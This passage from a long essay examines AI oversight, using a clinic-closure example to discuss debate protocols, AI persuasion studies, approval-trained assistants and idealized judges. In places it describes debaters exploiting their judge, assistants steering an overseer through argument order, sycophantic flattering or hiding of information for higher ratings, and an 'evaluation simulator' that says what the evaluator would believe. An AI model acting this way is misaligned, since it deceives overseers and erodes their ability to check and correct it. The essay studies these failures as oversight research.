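3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that smaller claim and continues until a person can judge what is left.

If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the clinic case, the estimator can assign 99% probability to each of the hundred steps and conclude that the whole calculation is probably wrong. The prover then has to name a step that deserves more than 99% and prove it. The burden of proof is therefore on the prover, whereas the old rules required the sceptic to find the mistake.

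Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion, so even a correct argument loses if it is unstable. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors found the error and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026.

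The result applies only to questions where somebody could write out a checkable case for the right answer, whichever answer that is, and there may be no such case for closing or keeping a clinic. Even if there were, the case would be very unstable because a half-point difference decides the question. Whichever debater had to act as the prover would probably lose. The proof also takes the person's judgments on the smallest questions as given. If that person discounts unwelcome arguments, the protocol's conclusion will rest on judgments that discount them.

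### Whether debate makes people more accurate

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so the experiments are about facts. The largest part of Rahman and colleagues' study compared debate with a lone AI adviser. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and collected 448 sessions of each kind. With two AI debaters, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the lone adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also helped people match their confidence to their accuracy.

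The comparison somewhat understates how useful a lone adviser would be, because the adviser in the experiment had to argue the wrong side half the time and a real assistant should be right more often. But the overseer most needs help with questions where nobody can tell whether the assistant is right, and the experiment is a reasonable warning about those.

Carro and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, the gain of about 16 points discussed earlier in connection with equal time. They also found that the people who were most confident after a debate were the most reliable. In this analysis, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident. An AI could treat confident verdicts as final and send the rest back for more reflection, but it would then send back most of them.

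Debate helps people somewhat, but they still get many questions wrong. It also fails under conditions that Carro and colleagues list in their review of earlier work. Short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text when the judges could not read all of it. Debate did beat a lone adviser in a later experiment, where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did no better, on the whole, than letting the judge answer directly. Debate also helps only if the debaters know the answer better than the judge does. This fits the reason for having assistants, since an overseer who understands the clinic as well as the AI hardly needs a debate.

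Debate works less predictably when the judge is an AI. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing, since each question had two possible answers. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a debate that helps Hugh will also help a small model of Hugh.

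Training brings a further risk, that debaters learn to exploit their judge. This happened in work from 2026 that Carro and colleagues cite, in which an AI became more accurate at mathematics by learning through debates before a weaker AI judge. Human readers have weaknesses to exploit too, since padding and jargon moved their verdicts on the detective stories in the last section.

### How far a conversation can move an overseer

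The debaters and advisers in these studies had no special training in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much AI systems change people's opinions when they try to persuade. Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 percentage points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved them 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

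The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence increased its effect by 27% over simply telling it to persuade, while tailoring the message to the person added less than a point. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, and 16.0% of them were inaccurate, which is roughly one per conversation. In the most persuasive set-up there were 22.1 claims, and 29.7% were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation.

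The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is some reassurance about the assistant's intentions but very little about the overseer's verdict, because an overseer who has heard twenty-two claims about maternity care in nine minutes is unlikely to have checked them.

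*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and earned bonuses for success, but the AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

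The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. An overseer's assistant could work under the same restriction. It could also be limited to a short written brief. In the 2025 study, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message of 200 words, which suggests that a brief would leave the overseer more independent than a chat. But a brief would also make a correct assistant less able to talk the overseer out of a mistake.

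These experiments concern political opinions, and the AI was instructed to persuade people. An assistant instructed to inform might have less influence, but it might not need much because people already trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students reasoning questions, such as problems in physics and probability, and let them discuss five of the questions with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they eventually followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

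Among students who got no feedback, five conversations with an adviser that was wrong every time did not change how much they relied on it. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An overseer who closes a clinic may get such evidence years later, or never, since nobody sees what would have happened if it had stayed open.

### An assistant trained on the approval it helps to produce

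Nobody can copy Hugh, so in practice a trained AI has to stand in for the copies, and the obvious way to train it is on Hugh's ratings. Hugh cannot sensibly rate answers to hard questions alone, so he consults the assistant first. The assistant therefore helps produce the approval that defines what it is supposed to do.

In the clinic case this can go wrong even if the assistant has no hidden agenda. One assistant might happen to favour closure and always present P first. Hugh then approves at +3.5, finds the advice convincing, and gives it full marks. Another might oppose closure and present R, P, Q. Hugh then rejects at −0.5 and gives this advice full marks too. Training would not correct either assistant, because both are doing what Hugh approves of on reflection, if the reflection includes them.

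Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier text of Christiano's essay, separates two goals that are easy to confuse. An AI can aim for the score that people would give after consulting that same AI, or for the score that HCH would give. Only the first goal is circular, because HCH contains Hugh and his copies and no AI. Christiano thought that aiming for HCH's score was much more likely to lead to good actions, and he identified it with the approval-directed agent. But engineers can build only the circular version, because nobody can collect ratings from an endless tree of Hughs to use for training.

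The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a possible way to keep an AI from manipulating its evaluator in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). If an AI tries to maximize the approval that a human evaluator, Hugh, will give later, then manipulating him is a good plan. But if the AI judges a plan by what Hugh thinks of it *now*, before anyone has carried it out, then "Brainwash Hugh so that he approves" gets a terrible score, because Hugh has not been brainwashed. Similarly, if Hugh has not yet heard any arguments, he would probably object to a plan to get the clinic closed by showing him P first.

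Another researcher, Abram Demski, had earlier suggested that Christiano's approval-directed agents work this way, and Byrnes sees something like it in ordinary pride. A man who admires an honest friend wants the friend's approval, yet feels ashamed at the thought of getting it by a trick, because he imagines what the friend would think of that. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved two remaining difficulties. A person can't inspect the billions of plans that an AI considers, so a learned imitation of the person has to do it, and the imitation may diverge from the person. Present-day Hugh also can't judge plans involving ideas he has never heard of, which was the reason for giving him an assistant.

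### Breaking the circle

If one assistant can control the verdict, the designer can try using several, so that each exposes the others' tricks. Suppose each assistant has a 10% chance of missing a serious objection. Two assistants that fail independently both miss it 1% of the time. Two that learned from the same ratings probably have the same blind spots, and if these are identical, both miss it 10% of the time. The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were two instances of a single model. The results for their AI judges suggest why variety matters. When copies of one model discussed a question, those that began with the right answer gave in more often than those that began with the wrong one, while in mixed groups those that began with the wrong answer gave in more often.

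Christiano's own answer is to start with a weak assistant, which a person can understand well enough to check and which probably isn't clever enough to manipulate anyone on purpose. With its help, the person can check a slightly stronger assistant, and so on, so that the overseer and the assistants already checked stay a little ahead of the AI under examination. The steps have the same weakness as ARC's chain of future selves, because if one assistant misses a mistake in the next, that flawed assistant then helps check the one after it. Byrnes doubts that the training methods based on this idea would ever produce very powerful systems. An overseer who tried the approach would at least find out early if it failed.

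The remaining reply is to keep to answers the overseer can check. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned whom to trust once they saw the correct answers. An overseer could test an assistant on questions with known answers, such as last year's journey times to the hospital, and trust it on other questions if it does well. Training could likewise reward true answers wherever someone can establish the truth.

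Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a limit to this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They call an AI honest if it gives the answer it believes most likely, and they compare it with an evaluation simulator, an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge to be true. The two behave identically on questions that the evaluator always gets right, so rewards and penalties on those questions can't distinguish them, but they differ on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that if training depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any one of several equally capable AIs, it may produce the evaluation simulator even when all the feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, any sufficiently capable AI will become the evaluation simulator, because that earns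 the most reward.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has answered a thousand questions about journey times, and the overseer has checked the answers and found them all correct. The overseer then asks how many women will arrive too late over the next ten years. The assistant may give its best estimate or the number the overseer would find believable, and its perfect record is equally good evidence for both.

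The theorem shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee an honest assistant, not that it will produce a dishonest one. Training might still produce an honest one if, for instance, honest answers are simpler to learn, or if researchers can look inside the model and reward answers that match what it believes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question asks for the value of one of them. Questions about the journey fit that assumption well enough, but a question about how much the promise to the village should weigh does not, because there the overseer isn't trying to find out what the assistant believes.

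## Which parts of the overseer's psychology may change

How much a promise to a village ought to weigh depends partly on the overseer's character, and no assistant can look it up. In the clinic example, that character includes a habit of giving unwelcome arguments half their weight. Suppose the designer imagines the overseer without this habit, but knowing the same facts and hearing the same arguments in the same standard order. R takes the tally to −2, P raises it to +4, and Q brings it down to +1, so the overseer approves a closure they would otherwise have rejected.

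Long thought can change a person by accident, which is one reason Christiano kept Hugh's reflection short. Here the designer changes the person on purpose and has to decide how far to go. The possible changes run from mild to drastic:

| What changes | Why a designer might change it | Why a designer might leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness and mood | Nobody would choose to decide a clinic's future after a sleepless night | A relaxed person may shrug off something that should alarm them |
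| Memory and speed | The overseer could keep the whole case file in mind | Some people forgive because they forget, and a perfect memory would preserve every grudge |
| Known biases | The order or wording of the arguments should not decide the matter | What looks like a bias may be a commitment |
| Empathy and imagination | The overseer cannot weigh a hardship they cannot picture | Feeling more for some people than for others can tip the verdict |
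| Unwanted desires | The overseer would be glad to lose them | Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless desire may want to lose it too |
| Basic values | The present ones may be cruel | The new verdict may no longer be the overseer's |

People disagree about which changes to allow between letting the overseer sleep before reflecting, which few would object to, and giving them new values, which many would object to.

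### Calm, confident and with nothing to gain

The political philosopher John Rawls's proposal belongs near the top of the table. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he hoped to find moral principles by studying the judgments of sensible people, so he had to say whose judgments count and when. His "competent judge" needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumed that ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones. The judge must also know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They must be able to imagine interests they do not share and give them the same care as their own.

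Even a competent judge's opinion counts only under certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain and no punishment to fear. They must have looked into the facts, given everyone concerned a fair hearing, and feel certain of their judgment. The judgment must not come from consciously applying a moral theory, and other competent judges must generally agree about similar cases. Lenman's *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015) summarizes a shorter list that Rawls later used in *A Theory of Justice*. That list excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or about matters that affect their own interests.

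Rawls's method has the advantage of leaving the person as they are. It discards judgments made in poor conditions instead of imagining a better judge, so nobody has to predict what a transformed person would say. Rawls also defines competent judges by their traits rather than their conclusions, because it would be circular to support a principle by citing judges chosen for accepting it. An AI's designer needs to do the same. If the designer keeps adjusting the imagined overseer until the overseer approves a particular decision, such as closing a clinic, that approval only repeats the designer's opinion.

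But Rawls could discard a doubtful judgment and move on to another case, while Arthur has to do something about the clinic. An overseer who rejects the closure at −0.5 hardly feels certain, and other competent judges would probably disagree, so the verdict fails two of Rawls's conditions. Rawls also preferred cases that were not especially difficult, where an AI least needs its overseer's reflection.

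It is also unclear whether calm people judge better. Carlsmith asks why anyone should prefer a calm judgment to a heated one. Lenman answers that a judgment made in fear counts if the person still stands by it after calming down. This is sensible, but it still lets the calm self decide. Someone who is furious about an eviction in the morning and indifferent to it by evening may have become wiser, or may have calmed down for an unrelated reason, such as having eaten.

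### The people we wished we were

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) allows much more to change. It proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these improved people's wishes agreed strongly enough, and would leave other matters open.

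Yudkowsky's example of becoming the person one wishes to be concerns Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up this reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to be free of it one day. The AI predicts that with less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not really want to kill Steve, although he has decided to.

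Yudkowsky measures the distance of such a change by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, where Yudkowsky puts the murder case, he would need a long education first. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. The further away an improved self is, the less authority it has to make the AI act, though it keeps much of its authority to make the AI stop. If people's distant selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons no one can now understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

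Under this rule, a far wiser overseer whom the present one could not understand would find it easier to keep the clinic open than to close it. That seems prudent, but it depends on treating closure as an action and keeping the clinic open as doing nothing. If births are safer in the city, delaying the closure will harm some families.

Yudkowsky was also wary of letting people do this to one another. He thought a human friend should go no further than what Fred would readily agree to, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. OpenAI's rule about the angry email is similar.

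A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the change in psychology as better self-knowledge and self-control. For example, someone might want to ban green shoes and believe that they are acting out of kindness. If they could read a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the idea. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. It also advises against making coherent extrapolated volition the goal of the first powerful AI, because it is too complicated.

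The question of control matters because people do not always wish to be kinder. Suppose the clinic's overseer feels sorry for the villagers, is ashamed of being soft, and wishes to be tougher. If that wish came true, the overseer would not care about the promise at all, and R would drop out. They would then hear P and Q, and approve at +4.5. The overseer would have the character they asked for, just as Fred does when his wish to be free of hatred makes him gentler.

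### Why improve anyone?

David Enoch's question of 2005, why anyone should idealize a judge if the judge is not tracking an independent truth, is harder to answer about character than about knowledge. As Sobel summarizes the argument, Enoch considered four answers:

- **An improved judge gets closer to the truth.** Enoch used the example of the watch to reject this answer.
- **Theories with an improved judge give the right verdicts.** Enoch replies that many theories could do that, and a theory needs something else in its favour.
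- **People already do this.** They try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume there is something to get right.
- **Ordinary thinking about value is confused, and the theory offers a replacement.** Enoch concedes that his argument does little damage to this answer.

Sobel's answer, that a person should understand what they are choosing, justifies giving the overseer facts but not curing Fred of hatred, since Fred may understand very well what Steve's death would be like. Judging by the title of his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch did not accept the argument even for facts. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. Telling Fred something he doesn't know and changing how he feels seem different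 enough to need separate defences.

Lenman's account of moral inquiry could be used to defend changing how someone feels. He thinks people who reason about morality are working out which judgments they can live by together, which is more like reaching a political agreement than making a scientific discovery. He wants to live in ways he can endorse on reflection, and he accepts that he might not have wanted this. Someone who does want it has a reason to prefer judgments they would still hold when calm, after hearing criticism, and knowing where those judgments came from, whether or not there is an independent moral truth.

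Learning where a judgment came from can change whether we trust it, as two of Lenman's examples show. He cares about the welfare of children, probably because humans are mammals who have few young and look after them, and learning this doesn't make him care any less. But suppose it disturbs him that a colleague often cycles to work, and he finds out that a hypnotist has made him feel disgust at any sentence containing the word "often". He would stop trusting the feeling. An overseer could look at where their own habits came from in the same way and ask the designer to remove those they would disown.

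This answers Enoch's question quite well for changes that the overseer would welcome both before and after. It gives no reason to impose a change that the overseer doesn't want. A change that the overseer welcomes only afterwards is suspicious too, because successful brainwashing has the same effect.

### No slot for the values

Carlsmith thinks it is impossible to hold a person's values fixed while improving everything else about them. If he is right, a designer can't avoid the problem by doing this to the overseer. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary paperclip-making robot whose programmers wrote its goal into a slot in its design. They can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to make sure it still wants paperclips. But they don't need to imagine Clippy reflecting to learn what it values, since they can read the slot.

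Humans don't store their values in a separate place, so anyone who wants to know what they value has to imagine them reflecting. The reflection is supposed to turn their mix of feelings, habits and opinions into something coherent. On the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values are whatever this reflection produces, so an instruction to leave the values unchanged during the reflection refers to something that doesn't exist yet.

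The designer could ask the person which parts to keep. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most people would give priority to the wish. Carlsmith asks why, since both are desires and differ only in that one is about the other. The overseer who wishes to be tougher shows that the desire about a desire isn't always the nicer one. And if the designer uses Harriet's present wishes to decide how to improve her, everything about her is scrutinized except those wishes. Letting an improved Harriet decide is circular, because the designer would first have to decide how to improve her.

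Carlsmith ends up thinking that a person has to choose at some point, and that imagined selves can only advise. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and replies that the friend can reject that self. This may well be right about the friend, but it doesn't help Arthur, who needs to know which imagined Hugh to follow when Hugh isn't there to reject any of them. Hugh would have to choose beforehand, at least in outline.

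### Raising only the abilities

A more promising approach is to improve the overseer's abilities without changing what they want. A rough test of whether a change improves an ability is whether it would help people with very different aims. A thief and a nurse would both benefit from a better memory, so memory is an ability. The test works fairly well for memory, speed and arithmetic.

It works less well for empathy and fear. Rawls counted sympathetic imagination among the capacities that help a judge reach fair decisions, which makes empathy sound like an ability. Suppose the designer gives the clinic's overseer more empathy, and the villagers' sense of betrayal becomes so vivid that R doubles to −4. Or suppose the designer makes the overseer less fearful, and half the weight of Q turns out to have come from fear, so Q falls to −1.5.

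| Change | After R | After P | After Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | Reject |
| More empathy | −4 | −1 | −4 | Reject |
| Less fear | −2 | +1 | +0.25 | Approve |
| Both | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | Reject |

Giving the overseer more empathy strengthens the verdict, but reducing their fear reverses it. Both changes sound like improvements, and neither gives the overseer any new facts about the clinic.

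Reducing fear clearly helps in some cases. In Carlsmith's example, Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand, but he is too afraid to do it. He wants to live, so courage works like an ability for him. The clinic's overseer might be afraid of what the local paper will print if a baby dies on the road, and Rawls would exclude that fear. But they might also dread the thought of a woman bleeding in an ambulance, and that dread is part of caring about her. A general reduction in fear would weaken both the fear of bad press and the dread.

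The designer could divide each trait more finely. Knowing what other people feel is an ability, since it is useful to a con man as well as a nurse, while being moved by it is a value. Likewise, estimating a danger is an ability and dreading it is a value. This is a better line, and an AI could partly respect it by telling the overseer what the women would go through, without altering the overseer. But knowing and caring are hard to separate in an actual person, as they were for Denny when he chose between the piano and the charity.

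Rawls's list of traits includes more than knowledge. His judge must consider every interest as carefully as if it were their own, which commits the judge to impartiality. Someone who believes they owe more to their own village than to strangers would see this as a moral demand, and could reasonably object if the designer counted it as an ability.

### When the AI changes the person

The same choice arises when a real person changes, and an AI may have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to obey the earlier Alice or the later one.

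Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. In the standard version, an AI takes actions that move the world from one state to another, and a single reward function scores each step. They add a set of possible "cognitive states", written θ, which include a person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The AI's action *a* can affect the person as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of every combination of next world and next person:

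T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

To score a course of action, someone must decide which of the person's cognitive states, θ, to use in evaluating each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. Suppose the AI shows him the videos three times, and the first showing converts him. The total is −300 by the original Bob's scores and +300 by the converted Bob's. If Bob scores each showing by the views he holds just before it, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

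**The earlier self.** Letting the original Bob judge protects him from the videos. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first encounters the AI, it will try to keep him that way, and will convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Following the earlier self's wishes can also change who a person is. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates being a poet. If the AI keeps serving the ambition, it keeps him miserable for a wish he no longer has.

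**The later self.** People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the later Bob decide. Under this standard, however, the AI gains by converting him, even if it has only one round. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o fits that account.

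**The self of each moment** seems the fairest judge of that moment, because it is the one living through it. But Carroll and colleagues studied simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. They proved that an AI using this standard and planning far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person would be more satisfied in the long run than the original could ever be. Making the AI plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. An AI that recommends articles this way will always choose clickbait, which pleases readers now and disappoints them later.

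**Agreement of all the selves.** Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI may act only if no reachable self would consider the result worse than if the AI had done nothing. Among the options that pass, it should choose one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every self welcomes, such as good teaching. But it often rules out every action, as in Bob's case, where the AI can only leave him alone. Every self also has a veto, however that self came about, so if an AI could make Fred less hateful, the hateful Fred could block the change.

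In the clinic case, the overseer with the halving habit rates closure at −0.5 and the overseer without it rates it at +1. If both rate keeping the clinic open at zero, requiring them to agree means it stays open. Both might approve of an intermediate step, such as asking the health authority about ambulances.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight standards and find that each either encourages influence that people would object to or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Another of these standards is based on the selves that the person would have become without the AI, which rules out the AI helping them to become better. Others treat one self as the correct judge, and Carroll and colleagues put both coherent extrapolated volition and the correction of biases in this group. Someone then has to decide which self is correct, and serving that self can still turn the real person into someone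 else, as happened to Derek.

They also point out that the mathematics can't determine whether an influence is good. Converting Bob can seem desirable if the same numbers describe, for instance, someone who hates exercise until a persistent coach gets him to love it. Their model also leaves out states of mind that the person cannot actually reach, which may include that of the person they wish they were. Its reward functions cannot directly score a change from one self to another, such as the loss of sadistic desire that Harriet wishes for.

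Later proposals face the same trade-offs. Byrnes proposes judging each plan by what Hugh thinks of it now, which is close to the earlier-self standard and so ties the AI to whatever flaws Hugh has now. Claude's Constitution (Askell and colleagues) leans towards the self of the moment on matters within a person's own life, so Claude would presumably remind Alice of what she had asked for and then order the fast food.

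### Whether the overseer's habit is a bias

Let *d* be the fraction of its weight that an unwelcome argument keeps. In the standard order, R takes the tally to −2, P adds 6*d*, and Q takes off 3*d*, provided that the tally is above zero when Q arrives, which requires *d* to be more than a third. The final tally is then

−2 + 6*d* − 3*d* = 3*d* − 2

This gives −0.5 when *d* is one half, and +1 without the habit, when *d* is 1. The verdict changes only when *d* rises above two thirds, so a designer who reduced the bias without removing it, say by raising *d* to 0.6, would still get a rejection, at −0.2.

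The habit has some value. People rely on someone who doesn't drop a commitment whenever they hear a good argument against it, and a promise would be worth little if the person who made it kept reconsidering it from scratch. The habit also gives some protection against a persuasive adviser who arrives after the overseer has formed a view. If the overseer values this steadiness, removing it would change their values, even if the change were described as correcting a mistake.

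Changing the order of the arguments helps to tell the two apart. Someone loyal to the village would discount P whenever they heard it, because P is a reason to break the promise, and would count Q in full, because Q is another reason to keep the clinic. Their tally would be −2 + 3 − 3 = −2 in any order, so they would always reject the closure. The overseer in the example approves at +3.5 when P comes first, so their habit favors whatever they hear first, regardless of the promise. If they learned this, they would probably want to lose the habit, and by Lenman's standard the designer should then remove it and accept the closure at +1.

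But the overseer might say that they believe in sticking to a first impression, wherever it came from. That would be an odd principle, though some people seem to live by it. A designer who removed the habit anyway would be overruling the overseer.

An AI that has seen only the standard order of arguments can't distinguish the biased overseer from the loyal one, because both reject the closure. If it assumes a bias and gives every argument full weight, it will close the clinic in both cases, even though the loyal overseer would have kept it open whatever the order.

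## One overseer or several

One reason to have several people reflect is that they can notice each other's biases. Someone who discounts unwelcome arguments may never notice the habit, but a colleague who heard the same arguments in a different order could reach the opposite verdict and ask why. A designer who uses several people has to decide whether they talk to each other and what rule combines their verdicts.

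### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is one person alone. In the standard order, this person rejects the clinic's closure at −0.5. It is clear whose verdict this is, but no one else is there to catch a mistake.

The overseer can also deliberate with copies of themselves. In HCH the copies only advise, but in the parliament that crazy88 and a co-author proposed, they also vote and trade. Exact copies who heard the same arguments in the same order would all vote the same way, so the parliament's members start from different moments in the person's life and develop along different paths. Someone then has to appoint them, and if most of the lives open to a person would drive them mad, a random draw would select mostly mad members. Trading is also difficult, because if one self rates the importance of an issue at ten and an older self rates it at five, no common scale shows which of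 them cares more.

Several overseers could talk and then vote, as a jury does, or they could reflect separately and let someone combine their verdicts. Versions of coherent extrapolated volition already differ on this choice. Yudkowsky imagined people who had grown up further together, while Nick Tarleton suggested in 2010 that an AI should extrapolate each person separately and have the extrapolated selves negotiate. Growing up together may lead people to share some of each other's concerns, whereas those who meet only at the end can do little except bargain.

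### What talk adds

Suppose three overseers each hear R, P and Q in the standard order, and one of them has also read about the ambulance base, S. If they reflect separately, two end at −0.5 and reject the closure, while one ends at +0.5 and approves it, so the clinic stays open by two votes to one. If they talk, the third overseer mentions S, the other two add 1 to their tallies, and all three approve.

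People often fail to pass on such facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people discussed in small groups which of several candidates was best. Some groups had an AI facilitator that worked with the whole group, some had one that worked with members individually, and some had none. Groups with the whole-group facilitator did best at bringing out the facts about the right candidate, but in half of those groups, at most one member finished the discussion knowing everything in that candidate's favour.

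Talk can also make people examine how their reasons connect with their choices. Political scientists measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index, as Flechtner (2026) explains in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how well their ratings correlate and how well their rankings correlate, and take the gap between the two figures. The index is

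1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

The gap is large when two people care equally about safety and the promise but want opposite things for the clinic, and at least one of them may not have thought the matter through. If they disagree about the considerations as much as they disagree about the policies, there is no gap, so a panel can score perfectly without agreeing. Across 12 citizens' assemblies with 407 members, on subjects such as climate policy and healthcare, the index rose by about 0.1 on average, and the members' answers moved about 6% closer together.

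Sometimes discussion barely changes a group's overall opinion. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the outset, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. An AI that had polled these people after their reading would have got the same answer without the session. Some members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but the organizers released no individual records from the later surveys that could show this.

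### What talk costs

In a meeting, everyone hears the arguments in the same order. Suppose three overseers with the halving habit reflect separately. One hears R, P, Q and ends at −0.5, another hears Q, P, R and ends at −2, and the third hears P, Q, R and ends at +3.5. The clinic stays open by two votes to one. If they meet instead and the member who favours closure speaks first, all three may hear P, Q, R and approve the closure at +3.5. The unanimous vote looks more convincing than the split one, although all three have made the same mistake.

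A result from the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet illustrates the loss. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of three people has a 60% chance of finding it. If they judge independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 people, the figure is about 75%. If everybody follows the first speaker, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many people there are.

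Discussion can also make a group more extreme by moving it further in the direction it already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this tendency the law of group polarization and gave two main explanations for it. Members of a group that leans one way mostly think of arguments for that side, so those are the arguments they hear. People also want the others in the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they know where the others stand.

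Sunstein tested this in Colorado in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. About sixty people, in ten groups, discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Five groups came from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. When members gave their opinions privately afterwards, the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group had become more alike. A panel drawn only from the clinic's village would presumably be more opposed to closure after meeting, even if nobody had brought a new fact.

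Sunstein acknowledged that deliberative polls work differently. Their organizers choose members at random, give them balanced materials and use moderators, and members don't have to reach a group decision. The South Korean panel moved only two points in the direction it already leaned, so these precautions may well work.

Another problem with having several overseers is that powerful members can drown out the rest. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two kinds of AI help for dissenters. Dissenters were notably more satisfied when the AI offered its own counterarguments. When it passed on their views anonymously, they felt frustrated and marginalized, because the others seemed to ignore the points and nobody knew who had made them. Senior members noticed that the AI's stance shifted with the group's, and trusted it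 less.

### The Habermas Machine

If members never meet, no one can dominate the discussion, but someone has to pass their views between them. At Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI to do this (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

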